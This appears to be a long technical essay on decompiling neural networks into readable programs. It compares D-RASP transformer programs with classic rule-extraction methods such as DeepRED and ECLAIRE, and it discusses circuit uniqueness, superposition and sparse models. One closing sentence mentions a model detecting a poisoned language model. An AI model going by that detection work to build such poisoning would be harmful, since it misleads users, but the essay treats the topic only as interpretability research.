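| Find the most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Find the more frequent of two bits | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Do this for three interleaved sequences | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort numbers | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy without repeated tokens | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy without repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
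| Reverse without repeated tokens | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Four tasks have fewer programs than patterns of connections, partly because a D-RASP program doesn't specify which head or layer does a calculation. The numbers inside the programs can still differ. Among transformers with the same connections, the correlation between corresponding matrices averaged 0.96 for sorting but only 0.67 for reversing.

Since separate training runs can produce different networks, a better test of uniqueness is to extract a program from the same network several times. Huang and colleagues pruned each of 21 transformers repeatedly with different penalties on length, and examined every result with a match accuracy above 0.9. For ten transformers, all the results were the same program. For 17 of the 21, the connections in each result were a subset or a superset of those in the published program, so the results varied mostly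 in how much the method removed. For the other four, at least one result kept some connections that the published program lacks and dropped some that it has. Huang and colleagues were not deliberately searching for rival programs, so more may exist.

### Bracket matching without a visible stack

The usual way to match brackets is with a stack, a list that holds each opening bracket until its partner arrives. A transformer could imitate this by attending to the most recent unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had found such attention patterns. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether these patterns are typical, using languages with several types of bracket and a limited nesting depth.

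Their main theorem concerns transformers with two layers, in which the first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket. Let s(x, q) be the score that the second layer gives to bracket x when the current bracket is q. For every matching pair of brackets and any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂, the balance condition is

s(open, q₁) − s(close, q₁) = s(open, q₂) − s(close, q₂)

A bracket pair that has already closed should not affect later predictions. The condition keeps the ratio between the attention on the opening bracket and the attention on its partner the same whichever closing bracket is current, so the two brackets' contributions can cancel. Under some technical assumptions, a transformer has to meet this condition to predict optimally at every length. The proof inserts more and more closed pairs into a sequence, which doesn't change the correct prediction, so their contributions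 must not build up.

Uniform attention meets the condition, because all the scores are equal and both sides are zero. A transformer can therefore solve the task perfectly with an attention pattern that doesn't reflect a stack at all. But the construction that proves this puts a six-layer MLP after the attention, so the structure is still present in another part of the network.

In experiments with ordinary training, transformers that predicted almost perfectly usually did not have stack-like attention. Those with more balanced attention generalized better, and penalizing imbalance during training improved length generalization. So the balance condition was a better guide to behavior than how individual attention patterns looked.

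Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component at a time, whereas D-RASP translates the whole network. The four-line program for brackets nested up to four deep uses uniform attention, which makes sense only together with the MLP that follows. Huang and colleagues' programs for depths 2 and 12 have 9 and 14 lines, and give opening and closing brackets unequal attention. In the 14-line program, a second MLP compensates for flaws in the first. The three transformers also had different architectures, so the depth limit may not explain the differences between the programs.

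### Several explanations of one small network

Each of the two XOR networks above fits only one of the two programs. Larger networks have more room for ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. They searched for explanations in two ways:

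- **Circuit first.** Find a subset of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, then look for logic gates whose values match the activations of its units.
- **Algorithm first.** Choose an algorithm, then look for groups of units that respond to interventions in the same way as its variables.

The second approach intervenes by swapping values between two runs. Suppose the network ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) runs on the input 0, 0, but its first hidden unit is given the value it has for the input 1, 0. The output changes from 0 to 1. Setting `only_a` to 1 in Program B has the same effect, so the program passes this test. A perfect score requires a match for every such swap.

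Neither approach gave a unique explanation. Many circuits reproduced XOR without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each achieved perfect scores in several different places.

XOR is an extreme case, however. It has only four inputs, so there are only 16 ordered pairs of runs to swap values between, and a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues also count one algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but these would be the same program in D-RASP, which ignores location. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed.

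*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for similar ambiguity in pretrained language models by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons on natural-language questions. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Some alternatives are real parts of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several pathways in the language model Llama-2 7B write the same answer at the same time, so a complete description would have to include all of them. Other alternatives depend on how researchers analyze the network. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits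 were not functionally interchangeable.

### How far interventions narrow the choice

Interventions can reject some programs that have the right outputs, but the result depends on the type of intervention. Researchers can break a component in a normal run and see whether the output changes, or restore it in a corrupted run and see whether the output recovers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how these methods differ:

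| Arrangement | Breaking one component | Restoring one component |
|---|---|---|
| Both components are necessary | Changes the output | Does not restore it |
| Either component is enough | Does not change the output | Restores it |

Backup components could be a problem for D-RASP. Its pruning penalizes length, so if two components do the same job, it will tend to keep only one. The program could then match the transformer perfectly and still omit half of the mechanism. If someone disabled the transformer component that the program kept, the transformer would continue to work.

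Interventions also need a rule for matching the network's states to the program's variables. Sun and Toneva discuss a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which implies that the test becomes almost meaningless if this rule can be arbitrarily complicated, because practically any network with the right outputs would then count as implementing the algorithm. D-RASP's exact translation is much more restrictive, because it requires the residual stream to be a linear combination of the program's variables.

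Sun and Toneva's method for comparing two networks doesn't require a choice of program. It has three steps:

1. Create a variant of one network by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task.
2. Check whether the variant's internal activations are closer to those of the original or to those of the other network.
3. Repeat this for both networks and calculate the share p of cases in which the variant is closer to its original.

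The score is 1 − |2p − 1|. It is 1 if the variant is equally likely to be closer to either network, and 0 if it is always closer to its original.

Sun and Toneva applied the test to language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. An average of 0.13 means that variants were closer to their originals about 94% of the time.

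They also proved that similar activations limit how much two interpretations can differ. The limit is weaker for more abstract interpretations, which more networks can implement. At the extreme, a program that treats the whole network as one unexplained step fits every network with the right outputs. A short program that keeps a large MLP has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contrasts a realist view with a pragmatic one. Realists think that a network implements a particular algorithm, so they need evidence that singles it out. Preferring the simplest explanation may not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, two equally minimal explanations are mirror images, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Pragmatists judge explanations by their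 usefulness, so any of several equivalent programs may do. Méloux and colleagues suggest prediction and control as possible standards of usefulness.

The pragmatic view is reasonable if the program only has to predict outputs on familiar inputs. However, programs that agree on those inputs can disagree on new ones. Suppose the task is to check whether a list of three numbers, each of which is 1, 2 or 3, is a permutation of 1, 2 and 3. One program sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3, while another looks for repeated numbers. They agree on every such list, but if 4 is also allowed, the sorting program correctly rejects the list 1, 2, 4 and the other accepts it.

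### Short rules and readable rules

A program can also describe the right mechanism and still be hard to understand. Rule extraction usually measured comprehensibility by size, and Fürnkranz, in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, argues that this is a mistake. Two rules for recognizing poisonous mushrooms illustrate the point:

| Rule | Poisonous mushrooms covered | Edible mushrooms covered |
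|---|---|---|
| The odor is foul | 2,160 | 0 |
| The veil is white, the gills are close together, there are no bruises, there is one ring, and the stalk above it is silky | 2,192 | 0 |

The first rule is easier to apply, but the second better describes the mushrooms it covers. Fürnkranz thinks people often find the second kind more intuitive.

In a crowdsourcing study by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), participants compared rules from four domains. In two domains, the length of a rule had no correlation with its rating. In the other two, participants found longer rules more plausible. Fürnkranz also quotes a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, which concluded that larger models were sometimes more understandable. (The quoted sentence also calls the correlation between size and understandability negative, which contradicts this conclusion.)

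These results are good evidence against using size alone, but they don't show that people understand longer rules better. Whether people find a rule plausible is a separate question. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, readers might prefer a detailed but wrong account of a transformer to a short and correct one.

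How users rate a rule also depends on whether its concepts are familiar. In a study of the quality of life in cities, two short rules both separated the cities well. Users gave high ratings to the one about having hosted the Summer Olympics and low ratings to the one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000.

Defining intermediate concepts makes a description shorter, but not always easier to follow. Parity on ten inputs takes 512 ordinary rules, but only 18 rules of two conditions each with intermediate concepts for the parity of the first two inputs, the first three, and so on. One of the 512 rules is enough to explain a single case, but with the shorter version the reader has to follow the whole chain. According to Fürnkranz, structured rules are therefore easier to interpret only if every intermediate concept is interpretable.

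### What one line of D-RASP can contain

In simplified notation, the D-RASP program for sorting numbers is:

```
1. larger = select(token, token, matrix A)
2. found  = aggregate(larger, token)
3. next   = element_wise_op(found)
4. scores = project(next, same token)
5. prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Matrix A favors numbers slightly above the current one. For the list 10 15 4 9, the program works as follows.

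| Current token | What receives most attention | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Marker after the list | 4, the smallest number | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | Nothing in particular | End marker |

The program has very few lines, but it depends on so many values that it is not much smaller than the network. Matrix A has 22,500 entries even without the markers, and line 3 is an MLP that matched no primitive. The transformer has 256 dimensions, so if the MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide, as in GPT-2, the MLP would have about 524,000 weights, more than half of all the weights in the transformer.

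Counting entries can also mislead in the other direction, because the rule "attend to the next larger number" summarizes most of the matrix. But this rule doesn't explain how the program stops. When no larger number exists, attention spreads out, and the MLP turns that into an end marker. The rule also doesn't show where the program differs from the transformer, which happens on about 10% of lists.

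Even experts can struggle to understand longer programs. One program from Huang and colleagues finds the more frequent bit in each of three interleaved sequences. They tentatively suggest that one of its calculations acts as a correction, and they found two other lines whose effects on the bits cancel out. Another transformer trained on the same task gave a much clearer program, with seven lines and higher match accuracy.

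Line counts would be more informative alongside the number of matrix entries and MLP weights that no primitive replaces.

### Complexity hidden in names

One way a primitive can shorten a program is by replacing a large matrix with a simple rule. For example, the primitive "same token" stands for a matrix of 22,500 entries, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A reader can learn the rule in a few seconds, so the program is simpler as well as shorter.

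The primitive `is_01_balance` is less transparent. Let x₀ and x₁ be the shares of 0s and 1s in a sequence. The primitive outputs three numbers:

- max(x₁ − x₀, 0)ⁿ
- max(x₀ − x₁, 0)ⁿ
- 1 minus the other two.

The method can set n to 0.5, 0.05 or 0.01. If 1s lead by 0.1, the first output is 0.32 with n = 0.5 but 0.98 with n = 0.01. With a small n, the primitive acts almost like a switch set by whichever bit is more frequent. Finding the more frequent bit is very close to the task itself, and the longer program for interleaved sequences uses this primitive, so part of the algorithm is in the library rather than in the program. At the extreme, a library with a primitive called `sort` would reduce the sorting program to one line without explaining how the transformer sorts.

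A fairer measure of a program's size would include the definition of every primitive it uses. When comparing many programs, researchers could count each definition once for the whole collection. "Same token" would then add very little to the size of each program, while a primitive that helps with only one task would shorten the total little or not at all.

A primitive's name may also describe its matrix only approximately. Huang and colleagues accept a primitive for a matrix if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning. They also multiply these primitives by 10,000, which makes attention almost all-or-nothing and brings back some of the idealization that D-RASP's softmax weights were meant to avoid. Using primitives doesn't always reduce fidelity, however. In the program for copying without repeated tokens, it raised match accuracy from 0.92 to 0.94.

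### Testing whether readers understand a program

Better tests of comprehensibility would require people to use a program. Fürnkranz notes that several definitions of interpretability already focus on whether people can use the knowledge. For decompiled transformers, two tests seem especially useful.

In one test, readers study a program and predict what the transformer will do on new inputs, while a control group gets only a description of the task. Both groups would do well on ordinary inputs, since anyone who can sort can predict a transformer that sorts correctly. The test should therefore include inputs on which the transformer makes mistakes or the program behaves unusually. For example, a reader who understood the copying program would expect trouble with the list 1 3 1 4 because a number repeats, while someone who knew only the task would confidently predict 3 after the first 1.

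**Editing behavior.** Readers propose a change to the program, and researchers check whether a corresponding change to the transformer has the intended effect. One of the counting programs contains a matrix that maps each number to the next, so a reader could make it count in twos by shifting the entries. Raising the limit in the depth-four bracket program would be harder because the limit is inside an MLP, and readers may know what they want to change but not find a number to edit. In both cases, someone would have to translate the edit back into the transformer's weights.

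Huang and colleagues report neither test. They interpreted the programs themselves and already knew what each transformer had been trained to do. Thurnherr and Riesen say a short RASP program takes several minutes to understand, but they estimated this rather than measuring it. A first experiment could be small, because the published programs are short and the transformers are available for checking readers' predictions.

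## From small networks to language models

Craven and Shavlik (1999), two of the leading researchers in rule extraction, argued in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that nearly a decade of active research had made less of an impact than it should have. They thought people needed readable descriptions of learned models more than ever, and that the field could still matter if it turned to several commonly overlooked issues. Generality was one concern in their own work, and they introduced TREPAN as more general than earlier methods.

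Networks then grew much faster than extraction methods improved. El Mekkaoui and colleagues count 81 distinct methods for feedforward networks, most of them suited only to shallow networks.

### Rules from deep networks

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, knew of no earlier algorithm that anyone had tested on networks with several hidden layers. Their decompositional method works backward from the output:

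1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. Its tests have the form "unit 2 is above 0.5".
2. For every test in that tree, fit another tree that predicts the result of the test from the layer before.
3. Continue until the tests concern the network's inputs.
4. Substitute the rules into each other, layer by layer, and delete contradictions and repetitions.

The number of rules grows most during substitution. If a rule has three conditions and each takes four rules to describe, the merged description needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer multiplies that number again.

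The test networks were small. The one with the most inputs recognized handwritten 1s from 784 pixels with only 15 hidden units. Even so, 65 of 141 runs with various settings failed, 54 because they exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory and the rest because they took more than a day. On the handwriting network, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and all 4 required pruning the inputs first.

DeepRED's best result came from a network that computes the parity of eight inputs. After seeing 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED produced rules with perfect fidelity, while a tree fitted only to the network's outputs did no better than guessing. The network combines its inputs in stages, so DeepRED could learn each stage separately and didn't need to see every combination of inputs. But Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand, so it was effectively a compiled network. The exact rules contained 1,024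 conditions, although an automaton needs only two states for the same task. On two networks trained on artificial data, DeepRED did better than the black-box tree on one and clearly worse on the other.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. ECLAIRE fits rules from each hidden layer directly to the network's output. For each rule, it then fits a single tree that predicts from the inputs whether the rule's whole condition holds. In the example above, one tree replaces three, so there is nothing to multiply. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the data.

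The table compares ECLAIRE with a slightly improved version of DeepRED and with a black-box tree learner that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Each entry gives fidelity and the average number of rules.

| Task | Hidden units in each layer | Black-box tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among ten | 64, 32, 16 | 53.0%, 1 | 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.4%, 87 |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical type | 128, 16 | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 |
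| Breast cancer, histological type | 128, 16 | 89.3%, 13 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 30 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC data | 64, 32, 16 | 85.4%, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE data | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.1%, 151 | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
| Recognizing 26 letters | 128, 64 | 60.3%, 468 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

ECLAIRE is a large improvement on DeepRED, whose 16,203 rules for the letters were about as faithful as random guessing, but it is less clear that looking inside the network helped. On four of the six tasks, the black-box tree came within two percentage points of ECLAIRE with two to ten times fewer rules, and on the letters it was more faithful. Using the hidden layers made a decisive difference only on XOR. ECLAIRE's final rules use only the inputs, so they don't describe the hidden layers.

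Some of these fidelity figures are also easy to reach. In the histological data, 91.3% of cases belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than any of the extracted rule sets.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE could produce about half as many rules from half the training data while losing less than half a percentage point of fidelity. Many of the rules therefore seem to reflect the amount of data rather than anything the network does.

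Depth alone doesn't rule out a short description. *RuleMatrix* (2018) used a black-box method to extract rules from networks with four hidden layers of 50 units each. Fidelity was above 90% on most of its data sets, with a suggested limit of about 60 rules. However, those data sets were ordinary tables with named columns.

### Layers that resist explanation

Fidelity can also vary within a network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for m-of-n rules that describe each unit in terms of the layer before it. They chose the rule with the lowest value of

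L(R) = E(R) + β C(R)

Here E is the share of inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β is the weight given to complexity. C measures, on a logarithmic scale, the number of conditions needed to write the rule without "at least m of". A 5-of-13 rule has 6,435 conditions when written this way, and a 3-of-4 rule has 12.

For one unit in an image classifier, the most faithful rule was a 5-of-13 rule. A 3-of-4 rule had 1.7 times as much error, and a single condition had five times as much. Repeating the search with different values of β shows how much each simplification reduces fidelity in each layer.

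Odense and d'Avila Garcez found the final layer of their convolutional networks easy to describe. Rules that used as few as 3 of its 128 input units often matched it more than 99% of the time. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both reasonably simple and reasonably accurate. They concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic, but that it could still explain some of its parts.

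That conclusion depends on their choice to divide each unit's continuous activations at a single threshold. A unit that carries information in its exact value would look inexplicable under this method. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz of the DeepRED group instead retrained deep networks to make rules easier to extract, much as Craven had done with his weight penalty (*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*).

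### Text, many tasks and stored facts

A rule such as "if the odor is foul, the mushroom is poisonous" is readable because someone chose and named the feature in advance. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) points out that researchers had mostly validated rule extraction on data with at most about 50 features. On text, where every word can be a feature, it took hundreds of rules to approximate a classifier closely. Each feature is also less informative, since one word or one credit card payment means little without the others around it.

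This is worse in a language model, because word order matters as well as which words are present. D-RASP partly solves the problem by using tokens and positions as its basic variables, but a large vocabulary makes those variables enormous. The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a single `select` operation that compares tokens with tokens could contain a matrix of 2.5 billion entries, about 20 times the number of weights in the whole network. Such a matrix is readable only if a simple rule such as "same token" can replace it.

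The exact translation would also be much longer. This GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its program would have more than 10³² lines, by the same count that gave 16 million for a model with four layers of four heads. Pruning would have to search a far larger space than in any experiment so far.

Two of the method's other restrictions look less serious. The method assumes a learned vector for each absolute position, but most current language models encode positions differently, so it would need a new translation for those encodings. It also needs layer norm to behave linearly, which the fine-tuning by Baroni and colleagues achieved in models as large as GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion weights. The program would then describe the fine-tuned model, which is close to the original but not identical.

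Language models also perform many tasks with the same weights. For a network that sorts lists, researchers can sample lists and measure match accuracy. They have no comparable sample of everything people might ask a language model, and high average match accuracy could hide complete failure on a rare task.

Stored facts limit how short a decompiled program can be, whatever method produces it. Suppose a model has learned the birth years of a million people, spread evenly over a century. Each year takes about 6.6 bits to record, so the list takes about 830 kilobytes. If the years follow no pattern, no program that reproduces them can be much shorter. A faithful program must also reproduce the model's errors.

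Decompilation could still be useful, because ordinary software contains data as well as instructions. The result might be a short procedure for looking up facts, together with a very long table. The networks that Ok and Lee's language models wrote for science questions had this form, and were easy to inspect despite their large tables. In an ordinarily trained model, the hard part would be separating the table from the procedure.

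### Induction heads and other sub-programs

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest it might contain readable sub-programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Their main evidence is the induction head, which earlier researchers had found in real language models.

An induction head and a head in an earlier layer together carry out the same steps as lines 1 to 4 of the D-RASP program for copying a list. If "Okonkwo" appears in a text as the tokens "Okon" and "kwo", then when "Okon" appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier "kwo" and copies it.

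In a language model, though, this program accounts for less of the prediction. Unlike in the copying task, the current token may have appeared 50 times before, followed by different words, and many other components also influence the prediction. So a program could describe an induction head perfectly and still predict the model's output poorly.

A fair test would replace the attention head with its program inside the model and measure how much the model's predictions change. Researchers would also need to describe when the head matters and when other components override it, because a collection of faithful sub-programs would not be a program for the whole model without that description.

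### How language models add numbers

Arithmetic seems a good place to look for sub-programs, since people know short algorithms for it. The evidence from language models is mixed.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced arithmetic in several models to a small set of neurons that each follow a simple heuristic. One neuron might respond when an operand lies in a certain range and raise the scores of the answers that fit. The right answer gets the highest total score, although no single neuron computes the sum. The sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted similarly combined many weak clues.

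Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a more orderly description in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, like the hand of a clock. On a circle with ten steps, each step is 36°. The number 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Together they make 432°, which is the same direction as 72°, or 2, the last digit of 12. A network can combine the angles using the identity

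cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Other circles, with different numbers of steps, supply the rest of the information about the sum.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that favors all answers ending in 2 looks like a separate heuristic when studied alone, but it could be responding to one direction on a ten-step circle. The difference matters for decompilation because a list of heuristics would be long and might have gaps, whereas a few rotations would make a short program. Researchers could decide between the two accounts by writing both programs and comparing their fidelity on sums the model gets wrong.

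*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another in effect looked up the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. This method is short enough to write as a program, but it is not the one taught in school.

### The unexplained part of an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. To build one, they replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute network. Error nodes in the graph hold the difference between the real activations and the substitute's. Researchers can then measure how much of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes and is therefore unexplained.

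Rules extracted from neural networks in the 1990s came with no estimate of how much of the network's mechanism they missed. Fidelity measures how often the rules and the network give the same output, so it doesn't show how much of the mechanism is missing on inputs where they agree.

The missing part was large. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the replacement network without error correction matched the original model's next token on about half of the test prompts. For comparison, a program in the D-RASP experiments had to match its transformer at every scored position on 90% of inputs.

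The quarter is also a share of prompts, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the graphs explain. Each graph explains one prompt, so even a complete graph would be closer to the rule for a single decision than to a program. To turn graphs into a program, someone would have to find what many of them have in common.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another option is to train language models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each component can interact with only a few others. Unlike Transformer Programs, these models keep continuous activations and ordinary attention, and they can generate text.

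To compare sparse models with dense ones, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, the OpenAI researchers pruned both kinds to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over a set of simple tasks, than those of a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. The old trade-off between fidelity and compactness therefore remained, but the sparse model needed a smaller circuit for a given accuracy.

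Removing each circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance on the task, although the circuit was only a tiny fraction of the network. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, which is evidence against the backup components that can make a pruned program misleading.

One circuit closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. It has a simple structure:

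1. One MLP neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double from single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there.
3. The model predicts a closing mark of the same kind.

This could be a short RASP program with one `select` and one `aggregate`, so it is a good example of a sub-program in a model that also does many other things.

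For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but the OpenAI researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even small language models today have hundreds of millions of weights.

A sparse model also has the same problem as a Transformer Program, because its circuits may differ from those in the dense model that people use. The OpenAI researchers addressed this with bridges, linear maps that translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers would still predict text well. This ties the sparse model to a particular dense model layer by layer, a stronger connection than similar accuracy. However, good predictions on ordinary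 text don't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism on unusual inputs.

### The dispute over superposition

Many researchers believe that dense networks resist symbolic description because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose two units, u and v, store three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, in directions 120° apart:

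u = A − 0.5B − 0.5C

v = 0.87B − 0.87C

Someone who tests the network with one feature at a time might propose the rule "B is on if v is above zero".

| Features that are on | u | v | Rule for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | Correct |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | Correct |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | Correct |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | Wrong |

The rule fails when B and C are on together, because they cancel out in v. The weighted sum −0.5u + 0.87v still identifies B, since it is above zero in exactly the rows where B is on, but it also fails when all three features are on, because it is then zero. Superposition thus mainly obstructs methods that assign a meaning to each unit, as the decompositional methods of the 1990s did. It is less of an obstacle to methods that first find the right directions, provided few features are on at once.

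Two recent studies cast doubt on how common this mixing is in neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

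If these findings hold for other models, they remove one of the main reasons to think decompositional extraction can't work on language models. Neurons with stable meanings would give a decompiler something like the named units that Towell and Shavlik relied on. Counting positive and negative activations separately would only turn some neurons into two variables.

They would not make the extracted program short, though. If a calculation passes through 20 neurons and each independently has a 90% chance of being clean, all 20 would be clean only 12% of the time. A neuron with one job may share it with many others, so a concept could still require a long list of neurons. The findings also concern MLP neurons, while attention heads communicate through the residual stream, whose individual dimensions need not mean anything.

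The connections between neurons are another problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse model of computer code, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in the dense models. A weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. A program needs clear rules as well as clear names, and the weights between neurons may not translate into clear rules even if most of the neurons have clear names.

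### Advantages over the 1990s

Towell and Shavlik could already read every weight in a network, but researchers now make much more use of this access by changing activations and observing the effects. Such experiments help with the old problem that rules with the right outputs may describe the wrong mechanism. DeepRED's evaluation could not have detected such an error because it measured only fidelity and size. The OpenAI researchers could show that removing a circuit damages the behavior it is supposed to explain. The result still depends on the choice of intervention, and backup components can hide a mechanism that matters.

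Target languages have also improved. Programs in RASP and its dialects avoid much of the length caused by unsuitable rule languages, such as DeepRED's 1,024 conditions for parity. But these languages don't shorten descriptions of stored facts or of large matrices without a pattern, and a library of primitives chosen for small algorithmic tasks may contain few that are useful for natural language.

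Some of the failed extractions would have succeeded with more computation. Most of DeepRED's aborted runs exceeded a memory limit no larger than what an ordinary laptop has today, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran their experiments on a 2016 MacBook with a six-hour limit. Current hardware also makes it practical to prune thousands of connections together or run millions of test inputs. But with more memory, a DeepRED run that fails while merging too many rules would finish but return too many rules. Where the size of an exact translation grows exponentially with depth, faster computers make it possible to translate networks only a few layers deeper.

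Language models can now do much of the work of interpreting a network, which is the newest advantage over earlier rule extraction. Craven and Shavlik had no assistant that could inspect thousands of units, guess their purpose and write code to test the guess. This ability has improved quickly. According to Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game-playing networks, regardless of which game each one played. By July 2026, Opus 5 correctly identified 28 of 29 small networks.

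Decompiling a language model may also take a manageable number of tokens. GPT-6 Astra used about 9,000 tokens to decompile its Breakout network, or 11 for each nonzero weight. At that rate, the smallest GPT-2 model would take about 1.4 billion tokens, which is a lot but not impossible. The estimate is very crude, because Astra's network, unlike GPT-2, began as a program, and the number of tokens could grow much faster than the number of weights.

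Automating the work of explaining a network does not ensure that the explanations are correct. Astra, for example, usually gave the wrong reason for picking out a poisoned language model. A language model could produce plausible programs for every component of a large network faster than people could check them. People would then shift much of their effort from writing descriptions to testing them, and for a large model the tests would still cover only a small part of its possible inputs.
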